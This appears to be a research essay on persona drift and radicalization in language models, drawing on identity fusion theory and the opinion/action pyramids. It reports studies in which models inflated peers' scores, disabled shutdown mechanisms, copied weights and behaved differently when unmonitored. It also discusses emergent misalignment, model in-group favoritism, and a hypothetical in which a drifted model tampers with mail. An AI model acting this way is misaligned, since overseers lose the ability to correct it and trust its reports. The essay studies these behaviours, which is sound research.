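An experimenter can separate the three processes by changing the earlier part of a conversation and keeping the last message the same. Most existing recordings are unsuitable because people and models constantly refer to what came before, so a shuffled conversation soon stops making sense. The experimenter could instead write 30 self-contained exchanges about one cause, each with a message from the user and an answer from the persona. Some would express a grievance, some would blame an enemy and some would justify violence. Every version of the conversation would end with the same message and questionnaire.

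In the invented example above, 30 exchanges gave the persona a probability of 96%. If evidence accumulates equally from all of them, shuffling them should leave this figure unchanged, and removing a random half should reduce it to 52%. Removing them all should return it to its starting value, apart from the effect of the final message. If only the final message matters, none of these changes should affect the probability. If there are gates, shuffling should reduce it sharply, and so should removing all the exchanges that blame the enemy, even if neutral text of the same length replaces them.

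Researchers should also compare the effect of removing early exchanges with that of removing late ones. If each exchange's influence gradually fades, the late ones would matter more, but removing exchanges only at random could make this fading influence look like accumulation.

An experimenter could test whether a persona's own answers increase its commitment by replacing them with neutral ones while keeping the user's messages. If the persona became much more moderate, that would mean the original answers had sustained its drift. Another version would keep the original answers word for word but attribute them to a third speaker. If this also made the persona more moderate, that would mean the answers had a stronger effect when they were presented as the persona's own.

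Finding that order matters would be the result most favorable to the staircase, but stories have an order too and could produce the same result. A second model would therefore have to predict the answers to the shuffled versions as well. The results would support the staircase only if the persona stopped at a missing step where the second model had predicted it would continue.

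## Identity fusion with a group

Some people will break the law for a cause but not die for it. Swann and colleagues developed the theory of identity fusion to explain why others say they would die for a group, and why a few do. Fused people feel at one with the group but keep their personal self, the sense of being a particular individual.

Identity fusion theory holds that people can identify strongly with a group while keeping a strong sense of themselves as individuals. Social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979, and Turner's later work describe ordinary group identification, in which people come to see themselves as interchangeable members of a group. On this view, the more a football fan in a stadium thinks of herself as a supporter, the less she thinks of herself as an individual. Her job and her taste in music may hardly matter to her until the match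 ends.

In 2012, Swann and colleagues summarized the theory in four principles. The examples here describe an imaginary soldier.

| Principle | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic personal self | A fused person acts for the group on his own initiative | He volunteers before anyone gives an order |
| Identity synergy | The personal and group identities strengthen each other | A personal insult makes him readier to fight for the battalion |
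| Relational ties | He cares about other members as individuals | He thinks of them as brothers |
| Irrevocability | Fusion tends to last | He still feels it years after leaving |

The last principle is probably too strong. Wright, An and Ahn (2025), in *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)*, note that researchers have found several ways people become less fused, though some attempts to reduce fusion, such as imprisonment, can backfire. In the current version of the theory, people can also fuse with a leader, a value or a belief. According to Gómez and colleagues, they can even fuse with a group they don't belong to, for example when its mistreatment offends their convictions.

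### How researchers measure fusion

The pictorial scale has five pictures of a small circle for the self and a large circle for the group, ranging from fully apart to the small circle inside the large one. People who choose the last picture count as fused. The small circle keeps its outline in that picture, which fits the idea that the self survives fusion. A later computer version lets people drag the circles to any position.

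The verbal scale has seven statements, such as "I am one with my group" and "My group is me". People rate each from 1 to 7, and the average is their score. Some statements are about the person's influence on the group, such as making it strong, which questionnaires about ordinary identification usually leave out. Another is about doing more for the group than other members would. This is close to willingness to make sacrifices, so some of the correlation between fusion and sacrifice may come from asking nearly the same question twice.

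### How people become fused

Shared suffering is one proposed route to fusion. People who go through something painful together often think about it for years, and it becomes part of how they understand their own lives. If they believe the same events changed the others, the group and the personal self come to share a history. In 2015, Jonathan Jong and colleagues found support for this in Northern Ireland and among Americans after the Boston Marathon bombing, where the link between suffering and fusion was partly explained by how much people had reflected on the experience.

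The other route is a sense of shared essence, which can come from common ancestry or from values people consider central to who they are. This sense helps explain how someone can fuse with a country of millions of strangers. In experiments published in 2014, Swann and colleagues had people in China, India, the United States and Spain focus on the genes or core values they shared with their compatriots. This made strongly fused people more willing to fight and die for their country. Reminders of shared values also made them see their compatriots more as family, which appeared to explain their greater willingness.

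### Trolleys and battalions

In 2010, Swann and colleagues gave Spanish participants a version of the trolley problem in which they could save five Spaniards from a runaway trolley only by jumping in front of it. About three-quarters of the fused participants said they would jump, compared with about a quarter of the others. In another version, a Spaniard was about to jump to his death to kill several terrorists. Fused participants were more willing than the others to push him aside and jump in his place.

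In 2014, Swann and colleagues published a second set of seven experiments that better separate fusion from other reasons for sacrifice. In one experiment, over 90% of participants agreed that sacrificing oneself was the moral choice, so fused people didn't simply have different moral opinions. Making people answer quickly increased self-sacrifice among the strongly fused and reduced it among the weakly fused, and so did reminding them of their personal selves. If fusion had made the personal self recede, this reminder should have made strongly fused people more selfish. Strongly fused people also paid little attention to how many lives they would save, whereas weakly fused people were more willing to die if their death would save more people.

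The trolley dilemmas in these experiments were hypothetical. A 2023 meta-analysis by Varmann, Kunst and colleagues confirmed that fusion is associated with extreme pro-group orientations, but most of the underlying studies measured what people say they would do. In the terms used for radicalization, this is mainly evidence about support for extreme acts. Some researchers have measured donations to group members in need, but donating a few euros is a much smaller sacrifice than dying for the group.

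In the best-known study of people who had taken real risks, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 members of Libyan revolutionary battalions in 2011. Nearly all chose the fully fused picture for both their family and their own battalion, so the researchers asked which bond was stronger. Among those who had fought on the front line, 45% named their battalion, compared with 28% of those who had provided support such as driving or repairs. Fused people may have volunteered for the front, or fighting there may have fused them. Either explanation would fit the theory, but the survey can't distinguish between them because it took place after the members had joined.

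Other evidence is less favorable. In the international tournament by Bélanger and colleagues, fusion added little to what other risk factors predicted. Gómez and colleagues interviewed former Tamil Tigers, 44 of whom gave a main reason for joining. Twenty of those reasons reflected the fighters' own identity. Of these 20, nine concerned relationships, typically the death of relatives, and only five concerned the Tamils as a group. This loosely fits the principle of relational ties, but the difference was not statistically significant. The interviews also didn't measure fusion, and those who joined after relatives died may simply have wanted revenge.

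Michael Hogg's uncertainty-identity theory instead holds that extreme groups attract people who are unsure who they are and how they should behave. People dislike this uncertainty, and a group with clear boundaries, strict rules and a strong leader resolves it. In a 2010 experiment by Hogg and colleagues, making students feel uncertain about themselves strengthened their identification with a radical group. The theory relies on ordinary identification, in which a person takes on the group's typical views and the personal self becomes less prominent. It therefore predicts that a secure identity from another source, such as a new profession, would make an extreme group less attractive. Fusion theory gives less reason to expect this, since a fused person already has a strong personal self. Both theories could be right about different stages of radicalization if uncertainty draws people into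 a group and fusion later makes some of them willing to die for it.

### What the self and the group would be

A soldier has one body, one set of memories and one life to lose. A language model's self is much harder to define, and the definition affects what would count as a sacrifice.

| Candidate for the self | Possible group | What it could give up |
|---|---|---|
| The persona | The cause or community it supports in the conversation | Its stated interests or its character |
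| The running copy | Other copies at work at the same time | Its task, its time or its remaining budget |
| The weights | Other models | Its parameters, by accepting retraining or deletion |

People can also fuse with a single person, so for a language model, the user could take the place of the group. A chatbot that tells a user "we" are on a divine mission uses the language of such a bond.

Copies of one model have identical weights, so they share as much essence as two agents could. But if the weights are the self, all the copies are the same self, and a copy that fails its task to help the others has not sacrificed itself for a group. Fusion requires a self and a group distinct enough that a gain to one can be a loss to the other.

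The running copy is easier to study, because an experimenter can give it a task and a budget and see how it uses them. But it is a limited kind of self, with little of its own to sacrifice. The task usually belongs to the user, so a copy that abandons it is mostly using someone else's resources. The copy also stops running when the work ends, whether or not it helped anyone.

### "We" and "they" in model writing

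Language models show group bias when they complete sentences that begin with "We are" and "They are". In a study published in 2025, Tiancheng Hu and colleagues had 77 models complete such sentences and classified the results by sentiment. Sentences about "we" were 93% more likely to be positive than sentences about "they", which were 115% more likely to be negative. Further training on partisan tweets increased the bias, and removing biased sentences from that training text reduced it.

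The human equivalent is ordinary in-group favoritism, which people show even toward groups that mean nothing to them and that they would not die for. In 1971, Tajfel and colleagues divided schoolboys into groups, supposedly by their taste in paintings, and found that the boys gave more money to anonymous members of their own group.

The "we" in these sentences also probably does not refer to any group the model belongs to. Sentences that begin with "We are" often come from companies describing themselves favorably. A model that has learned how such sentences usually continue will write something positive whether or not it favors anyone, as the context-continuation account predicts.

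In December 2025, Prama and colleagues reported that assigned personas change us-versus-them bias in language models. They studied five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1. The models favored "us" even in their default persona, but conservative personas expressed more hostility toward outsiders, while liberal personas expressed more solidarity with their own side. If one line of instruction can change which group a model favors and how, the favoritism belongs to the character that the instruction describes, and it is easier to change than the loyalty of a person fused with a group.

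Evidence from inside the network is equally ambiguous. The collective-to-individual component that Lu and colleagues found in Qwen and Llama suggests that these two models represent something like the difference between "I" and "we". But a collective character such as a swarm has no separate individuals, so movement toward the collective end would resemble a loss of the personal self, as in ordinary identification. A fused persona would have to be strongly individual and strongly collective at once, which a single line between those extremes can't represent. Researchers would need two separate directions, one for the strength of the individual character and one for its bond with the group, and evidence that both can be high in the same answer.

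### Favoring one's own model family

Whether a model gives up resources is a better test than what it says, because giving them up can leave the model worse off. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) placed five models in seven work settings with another model. They looked for behavior that appeared to take the other model's welfare into account, such as comforting a subagent after a hostile code review. In one setting, a model had filled a shared computing queue with its own jobs, and a newcomer couldn't make progress unless the model gave up some of its places.

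Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than others, and Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse. Averaged over the settings, these differences reached 13 percentage points. Grok was also the most willing to give up places in the queue. Fusion should produce both a willingness to make sacrifices and favoritism toward one's own kind, but the two don't necessarily occur together in these models.

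Cassel and colleagues then separated the other model's identity from its label. In a setting about sharing purchased resources, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, but to Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%. When the researchers varied the label and the underlying model independently, only the label had a clear effect, so the difference in treatment can't have come from how the other model behaved.

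Shared essence could explain this, since a Claude label indicates a common origin, much as a reminder of common ancestry does for people. But Cassel and colleagues also note that a model has some reason to trust another that probably reasons as it does. They cite related work in which models cooperated more with partners they were told resembled them. In a game where two players choose at the same time, even a selfish player does better by cooperating if it expects its partner to make the same choice. Claude's written justifications don't show which explanation is right, because they rarely mentioned identity. Claude usually wrote that giving resources to a Claude was efficient, and that it refused other models because it needed to focus on its own task.

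The favoritism was also uneven. Claude showed almost none when it managed a subagent or met a struggling peer, and the bias it showed when monitoring conversations disappeared when the test was repeated. Fusion should produce loyalty in most situations that affect the group.

Other results look more like sympathy than loyalty. In a version of the peer setting where Claude could help the other agent only by abandoning its own task, it kept working when the agent showed moderate distress or less, but nearly always helped when the distress was high. People also abandon what they are doing to help a distressed stranger, without feeling at one with that stranger.

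Claude also took the downside of helping into account. When it monitored conversations between agents, it always intervened in a hostile exchange if fewer than three other conversations would go unreviewed as a result. It intervened less often as that number rose toward 200, but only in three of the six exchanges tested. This resembles how weakly fused people behaved in the trolley experiments, where they cared how many lives they would save. The comparison is loose because the downside fell on the other conversations and not on Claude.

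### Protecting other models from shutdown

Models have also disobeyed instructions in order to keep other models running. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each had to evaluate another model's work or manage the server that stored that model's weights, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the other model. They inflated its scores, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server, at rates of up to 99%.

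The models protected other models even though "the peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all," as Dawn Song, who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). They learned about the relationship from documents they came across while working, which described past cooperation as good, mixed or bad. They protected good partners most, but also protected some they recognized as uncooperative.

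AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language report that relies on the German newspaper Bild, describes a similar experiment from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford but gives little detail. It reports that agents tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases. One agent compared shutting down another system to murder if doing so destroyed the data holding that system's context, memory or identity. On this view, a model's self would lie in its records rather than its weights. But people have written a great deal about whether deleting a machine's memory would kill it, and the agent could have been repeating that writing.

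#### What the replication found

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated part of the experiment by Potter and colleagues with five of the eight models. In the documents, trust between the two agents was rated 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In most scenarios, the models again protected a partner more when trust was higher. The rates were less stable than this pattern. Those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini with an unchanged setup, so Google may have changed the model in the meantime.

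The replication added a comparison that is more relevant to fusion. In four models, it replaced the endangered AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as the AI, with no significant difference. The comparison could have missed a small difference, and it used only the version in which models learned about the relationship from a memory summary. Still, the result counts against loyalty to other AIs as the main cause. A general reluctance to harm a colleague would explain it better, and so would the many stories in which a decent character protects a coworker from an unfair boss.

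The effect of trust resembles the principle of relational ties, but it also resembles reciprocity, in which people return favors to those who have helped them. Reciprocity doesn't require any merging of identities. Someone who read a file describing a loyal partner would probably expect the next chapter to include some loyalty in return.

Within the Qwen 3.5 family, smaller models generally protected their partners more than larger ones did. If this behavior depended on a well-developed sense of self and group, one would expect larger models to do it more. The replication suggests that small models may have learned less from safety training, or may take the forbidden action without a particular motive. This can't fully explain the behavior of large models, because when Kimi K2.5 protected a partner, 99% of its written reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and gave a reason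 for going ahead, according to the model that classified the transcripts.

#### Whether anyone bears a cost

In most of these scenarios, the protecting model had nothing obvious to lose. The exception compared monitored and unmonitored work, and under monitoring the instructions warned the model that disobedience could lead to retraining or replacement. Some models graded honestly when they expected monitoring and protected their partner when they didn't. A fused person in the trolley experiments would accept death to save the others, whereas these models helped only when they seemed unlikely to be punished for it. This difference doesn't rule out fusion, since a resistance fighter also hides from the police so that he can keep fighting.

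Potter and colleagues also report that models protected themselves more when a peer was present. Identity synergy could produce this, because a model would treat a threat to the group as a threat to itself. But a prompt about two AIs facing shutdown also contains twice as much about shutdown, which could have the same effect. Only an experiment that makes the model choose between its own survival and its partner's could show whether it would give up one for the other.

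The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closest to making a sacrifice. METR found that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the "collective". But recruiters had often looked for agents with little budget left, and an agent that is nearly out of budget and believes its task is impossible loses very little by failing. Cassel and colleagues add that the agents may have treated the whole swarm as themselves, in which case they weren't helping others. Training agents to work in groups could also have rewarded this behavior directly.

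So models do sometimes give up a task for others, but none of these experiments shows that they have a stable personal self to which the loss mattered. Without such a self, there is nothing to fuse with the group. A model could show the favoritism in the sentence completions, or protect a colleague, without having one.

An experiment could test for fusion in a language model agent by borrowing the reminder of the personal self from Swann and colleagues. The agent would work on its own task with a limited budget, and could then spend that budget on rescuing a group of agents with which it had shared a long series of failures. In half the runs, a message just before the choice would remind the agent of its own name, record and progress. Fusion theory predicts that this reminder would make a strongly fused agent more willing to give up its budget and a weakly fused one less willing. In stories,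 characters probably hesitate when reminded of what they have to lose. If a second model that had read the transcript predicted hesitation and the agent became more generous, text continuation would be a poor explanation for the agent's choice. The researchers would also have to place several ordinary tasks between the shared failures and the choice to help distinguish fusion, which should survive them, from persona drift, which often fades.

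### Scoring fusion from text

Such an experiment would need a measure of fusion to sort agents into strongly and weakly fused. Asking a model to rate its agreement with "My group is me" would mostly show what it had learned about questionnaires. Wright and colleagues developed an alternative, the Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS), which estimates a person's answers on the verbal scale from their ordinary writing.

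The idea is that fused people use words for themselves and words for the group almost interchangeably. CLIFS hides every word for the group in a text and has a small language model estimate how well words such as "I" and "me" would fit in the gaps. It then hides the words for the self and tests words for the group. For example, "my country needs help" becomes a sentence with a gap, and the question is how probable a word for the self would be there. In each gap, CLIFS adds up the square roots of the candidates' probabilities, so that very small values still count, and then averages over the gaps. It combines the two directions as

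f = 2AB / (A + B)

*A* is the score for replacing group words with self words, and *B* is the score for the reverse. If *A* were 0.6 and *B* were 0.2, *f* would be 0.3, less than their ordinary average of 0.4. The formula gives a lower score when closeness is one-sided because fusion is supposed to go both ways. Another measure tests how well words for family members fit in place of group words.

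Besides these measures, CLIFS uses word counts from earlier research and two other neural networks that pick up patterns nobody has interpreted. Features from one of these networks influenced its decisions most, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the writer treated self and group as interchangeable.

Wright and colleagues trained and tested CLIFS on essays by 871 Americans about their country, religion or university. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.63 with people's answers on the verbal scale, which runs from 1 to 7, and were off by about one point on average. On 97 essays about universities, it sorted people into low, medium and high fusion somewhat better than a research assistant did, though GPT-4o did better still when given similar essays as examples.

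They also report that CLIFS improved an existing method of assessing violence risk by more than 240%. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the existing method scored 0.18, no better than always guessing the same category, and the version with CLIFS scored 0.62. But feeding the existing method's outputs into a standard machine-learning classifier raised the score to 0.53 without CLIFS, so CLIFS itself added only 0.09. The texts came from just 15 manifestos, including those of Anders Breivik and Martin Luther King. Passages from the same manifesto could appear in both the training and the test data, so the system may partly have learned to recognize authors. The results don't show that it can identify which of many angry people will become violent.

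#### Applying CLIFS to language models

Researchers could run CLIFS on a persona's messages turn by turn. If the score rose when the persona worked with a group through repeated failures, but stayed flat when it did the same work alone, they would know the shared experience had made its writing more like that of fused people. They could also check whether the score rises before hostility does or at the same time. Comparisons within one model would be more reliable than comparisons with people, because CLIFS was trained on short essays by Americans, and model-written text may be more predictable than human writing for reasons unrelated to fusion.

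The CLIFS score could not show that the persona is fused, and the way Wright and colleagues built CLIFS makes this clear. They had few essays, so they had GPT-4o write more, telling it each time what kind of thing it was attached to and what it would score on the verbal scale. Asked to be someone with a score of 7 for an ideology, GPT-4o wrote that environmental sustainability was "the very pulse of my existence". GPT-4o wrote about a quarter of the enlarged set. Its essays and translated copies of human essays together improved the trained systems' accuracy on essays by people by roughly 10% on average.

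GPT-4o's imitations were apparently good enough to help a program recognize fusion in humans, although GPT-4o was following an instruction to match a given score and would have written the opposite for a different score. An experimenter could use the same instruction as a control in the rescue experiment. Some agents would share the failures with the group, and others would only be told to write like someone with a score of 7. If both kinds of agent wrote equally fused messages and gave up equally large shares of their budgets, the shared experience would have had no effect beyond what role-play can produce.

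## Role-play, stated attitudes and conduct

GPT-4o wrote like someone fused with an ideology because researchers told it to. Most other evidence of extremism in language models is also text they produced, such as a rating on a questionnaire or an essay about unfair bosses. How well this text predicts a model's later conduct depends partly on what a persona is. Even in people, expressing radical views is a poor predictor of acting on them.

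### Opinion and action in people

*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) replaces the idea of a single path to terrorism with two pyramids, one sorting people by what they think about a cause and the other by what they do for it.

| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels personally obliged to use violence | Attacks civilians |
| Third | Thinks violence is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
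| Second | Believes in the cause but doesn't justify violence | Takes legal political action |
| Base | Doesn't care about the cause | Does nothing for it |

People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone high in one may be at the bottom of the other. McCauley and Moskalenko claim that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. Other people act without such ideas, for example out of revenge, for status or to help a friend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face look more like this second group, since they did serious harm with no reported ideology.

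A later article by the same researchers, *QAnon* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2021), reports that about 3% of American Muslims in repeated polls agreed that jihad was a personal moral obligation, which it projects to about 75,000 adults. It also reports that fewer than 100 American Muslims had links to terrorism between 2016 and 2018. The 75,000 estimate is shaky because 3% of the 2.15 million adults cited is closer to 65,000, one of the polls questioned only 211 people, and some respondents may have understood jihad as a spiritual struggle. But even if the true number were only 6,500, fewer than 2% of them would have had links to terrorism in those years.

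Their figures for QAnon are less useful. In one poll, 17% of Americans, a share they project to 36 million adults, agreed that a satanic elite was trying to control politics and the media, while only 56 QAnon followers had committed ideologically motivated crimes. But a person can believe in such an elite without thinking anyone should attack it, so this comparison sets a fairly low level of the opinion pyramid against a high level of the action pyramid.

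Researchers who review the causes of radicalization now often distinguish between these outcomes. In *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) ask why some radicalized people turn to violence while most "remain inert". Their meta-analysis drew on 127 studies and, as Bélanger and colleagues report, found 37 statistically significant correlates of radical intentions. But intentions are self-reported. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) cites scales that separate the intention to take part in legal activism from the intention to break the law, but these also rely on self-reports.

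One study that McCauley and Moskalenko describe compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals from the same countries. Both groups distrusted their governments and felt excluded from society, so these grievances alone would not have distinguished them. The nonviolent radicals were more likely to have jobs, to have been to university and to have joined political protests. The terrorists hated Western society more and had a shallower understanding of Islam.

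Opportunity also affects whether people act on their opinions. Humam al-Balawi called for jihad on the internet for months but took no violent action until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan. If he had stayed at home, he might have remained one of the many people with radical opinions who never act.

A language model with software tools has an opportunity to act as soon as it starts work. It produces opinions and actions in the same way, by writing text that the software either shows to a user or carries out as a command. The gap between opinion and action could therefore be much smaller in models than in people. Most experiments on radicalized models can't show whether this is true because they measured only opinions and intentions. The personas in the experiment by Seckin and colleagues said they would go to war but had no means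 of doing so, and the models in the overwork survey only rated political statements and wrote about their work.

### Three views of what a persona is

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising actor. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model estimates what is likely to come next in human writing.
2. If its context begins by describing a character, the likely continuation is what that character would say.
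3. Each new message adds to the description and can overwrite it.
4. The model never commits itself to one character, but keeps open all those that fit the text so far.
5. Beliefs and goals therefore belong to the characters, and no true voice lies behind them.

Shanahan and colleagues support the fourth step with the game of 20 questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model asked to think of an object doesn't choose one, and only keeps its answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, where the model names the object, it will sometimes name a different one that also fits the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge an exception, since a model could write down its object in notes hidden from the user. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, so they could commit to a plan in the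 same way.

On the role-play view, a character turns extreme because the conversation has changed the part the model is playing, whether or not the user intended this. The training text contains familiar parts, such as the rejected lover or the computer that attacks people to protect itself. On this view, the model had no convictions to abandon. Shanahan and colleagues make this argument about models that have only been pre-trained, and say it is unclear whether the argument holds after further training.

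Marks and colleagues also treat the assistant as one of many characters that a network can simulate, but they give post-training a larger role. They think it refines the assistant's traits, and that these traits largely explain what the model does. If so, the assistant's remarks are evidence of its character and of how it will behave elsewhere. For example, if the assistant believes people have mistreated it, the network may portray it as resentful, and a resentful assistant might sabotage its developer's work. An overworked model's complaints would then be a warning to take seriously.

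They also discuss a less familiar possibility, that the network continues a story about the assistant. They compare this to the television series *Breaking Bad*, whose main character starts out decent and becomes corrupt. The assistant could become extreme without any motive, because the plot required it. Even someone who understood the assistant's character perfectly would fail to predict the change.

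One of their experiments suggests that a trained character's preferences can affect what the model writes for other speakers. The researchers wrote a user message promising the model a probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In similar tests, the version that had only been pre-trained typically gave the two results equal probability. If an extreme persona's preferences spread in this way, it would be harder to regard them as just role-play.

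A third view is that a persona is only a pattern in the output. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) defends a version of this view. It argues that in people, a trait affects conduct as well as speech. Post-training makes a model describe its personality more consistently, but these descriptions don't reliably predict what the model does. The paper concludes that current training methods "shape outputs rather than dispositions". If this is right, a model that turns extreme has changed how it writes about certain subjects, and nobody can infer from that change how it will use a tool.

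None of these views implies that a model is safe. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a character with access to email or a bank account can do real harm, and that a user who has sent it money gains nothing from learning that the model was only playing a role. Their point is sound, but it applies only if the character tries to cause harm when it can. According to the pattern view, a character that talks about violence may never attempt any.

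### Whether questionnaires predict conduct

Han and colleagues tested whether models act in line with their self-descriptions. They gave twelve post-trained models two questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on self-control, followed by tasks that psychologists associate with these traits. In one task, a model decided how many cards to turn over when some earned points and others lost points. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. Changing its answer to match the user's counted as sycophancy. The remaining tasks measured social bias and whether the model judged its own certainty accurately and consistently.

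About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. A conventional 5% threshold would produce far fewer by chance, so the models' self-descriptions contained some information about their conduct. But only 52% of the significant associations ran in the direction that research on people would predict, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who interpreted the self-descriptions as if they came from a person would therefore have predicted the wrong direction about half the time.

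Assigning personas also changed how models described themselves more than how they behaved. Models told to be agreeable described themselves as much more agreeable, but they gave in to the user's opinion hardly more often than before. Models told to have strong self-control reported more of it but took about as many risks in the card game as before.

There are several reasons to interpret this result cautiously. Post-training had made most self-descriptions more uniform, leaving less variation that could predict anything. Larger models also did somewhat better, and in the largest Qwen model 82% of the associations ran in the same direction as in humans, the only result clearly above chance. None of the models had a separate reasoning stage, so newer models may behave differently. People's attitudes also predict their conduct poorly. A 1969 review that McCauley and Moskalenko cite found that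 attitudes were more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to behavior than closely related to it.

A model's conduct can still change along with its words. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, persuasion changed both stated positions and tool choices, but not always to the same extent. To find out whether a radicalized persona would misuse a tool, researchers therefore have to test it with the tool.

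### Extreme ratings from a damaged model

A model can also give extreme ratings without having moved toward any cause. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found this in models with emergent misalignment. The usual explanation for emergent misalignment is that harmful training moves the assistant toward a villainous character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation, having identified a "toxic persona" feature inside a model that researchers could use to increase or reduce the misconduct. Costa and Vicente propose that the training also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart and play them consistently, which they call persona-model collapse.

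They had four models each play 100 personas and answer 30 questions about morality, ten times per question. For example, a tour guide specializing in Himalayan flora had to rate, from 0 to 5, whether all children need to learn respect for authority. The researchers tested each model in its original form, after training on insecure code and after training on secure code. GPT-4o gave these results:

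| Measure | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 0 or 5 | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Cases where repeated ratings differed by at least 4 points, out of 3,000 | 0 | 2 | 109 |

The second row is the more surprising one. After training on insecure code, the same persona could strongly agree with a statement on one attempt and disagree on the next. Costa and Vicente measured this instability across all the questions with a robustness score:

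R = 1 / s

Here *s* is the average standard deviation of the repeated ratings. *R* fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code, so the ratings varied roughly four times as much. It also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so retraining of any kind caused much of the instability. But when the secure-code models changed a rating, it was usually by one point, while the insecure-code models more often changed it by two or more.

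None of the models showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes in a task of looking up numbers in a table, so the models hadn't simply become less capable. Most of the insecure-code models also rated care and fairness highly, whereas the original models gave both low ratings when they played toxic characters, so the change wasn't simply a matter of playing a toxic character.

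Costa and Vicente also looked inside Qwen3. They gave it 1,000 personas, recorded its activations for each and calculated how many directions the differences between personas effectively occupied:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each *λ* is the amount of variation along one direction. If four directions each have a variation of 1, PR is 16/4 = 4. If one has 7 and the other three have 1 each, PR is 100/52, or about 1.9, because most of the variation is along one direction. Moving every persona the same distance toward villainy would leave PR unchanged, so a lower PR indicates some other change.

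In the final layer, PR fell 10.5% after training on insecure code, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the change after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two differed by only about half a percentage point. The effect is small and comes from one training run of each kind. Qwen3's open-ended answers also became much less coherent after both kinds of training, with a slightly greater loss after secure code, so the training may have damaged more than the model's personas.

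The behavioral results are still a useful warning for research on radicalization, because a study that counts only extreme ratings could mistake damage to a model for conviction. A person who converts to a cause should move toward that cause and give much the same answer when asked again. The damaged models gave more extreme ratings on questions that didn't share a cause, and their answers became less stable. Drift within a conversation doesn't change the parameters, so it can't cause this kind of damage, but researchers can still repeat each question and check which way the answers move.

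### How deeply a model holds a belief

An actor stops defending a character's opinions when the play ends, while a convinced person usually defends their own against anyone. Researchers have tried a similar test with false facts implanted in language models. One way to implant a false fact is to retrain a model on thousands of news articles and textbook passages, written by another model, that take the fact for granted.

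*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared implanting false beliefs through retraining with inducing them through a prompt. Simply stating the fact in the prompt had the weakest effect. This worked better on a model that the researchers had trained to treat facts in its prompt as true, using documents preceded by the facts they assumed. But even this model's beliefs didn't hold up when a user disputed them over several turns. Beliefs were more resistant in models retrained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

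Retraining can implant a belief from documents that the model could recognize as fake. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), an unmodified Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, meaning probably machine-written. Training on them still changed its beliefs, and each retrained model rated the documents on its training subject as more realistic than the original model had. People can also come to believe propaganda they once recognized as false, but a reader who recognizes a forgery at least has a chance to reject it.

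Persona drift comes from the context, so opinions a model picks up in a conversation are probably closer to the prompted beliefs, and easier to argue away. This fits the conversation in which Qwen drifted far from its default persona and returned after a few ordinary questions. But political attitudes may behave differently from factual beliefs, and a long conversation includes the model's own earlier answers, which could make its opinions more stable.

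If a model gives up an opinion easily, that is fairly good evidence that it wasn't committed to it. Holding firm is only weak evidence of commitment, because a model playing a fanatic should also hold firm.

### An angry citizen in three versions

Suppose a town council decides to close the local hospital. In the first version of the case, a developer tells a model to play a citizen furious about the closure, and the model writes that the councillors deserve to have their windows smashed.

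In the second version, the model starts as the ordinary assistant. A user whose mother depends on the hospital talks to it for thirty turns. The assistant begins to write "we", then blames the council for every death in the town, and ends with the same sentence about the windows.

In the third version, one of these conversations continues with a real task. The model gets access to the council's mailbox and has to sort letters about the closure. It could quietly delete letters that support the council, or send a councillor's home address to a protester who asks for it.

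In the first version, the model has been told to play an angry citizen, so the sentence about the windows is mainly evidence that it follows instructions. In the second, the model has drifted into that attitude, and the same sentence is evidence that an ordinary conversation can lead the assistant to approve of violence. Its developer would want to know that whatever the explanation. The three views of personas differ mostly on what happens to the letters.

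| View | After an assigned role | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Tampers if the task reads like another scene | Tampers if the task reads like another scene |
| Persona selection | The assistant drops the role and sorts the letters properly | May tamper if the network now portrays the assistant as resentful |
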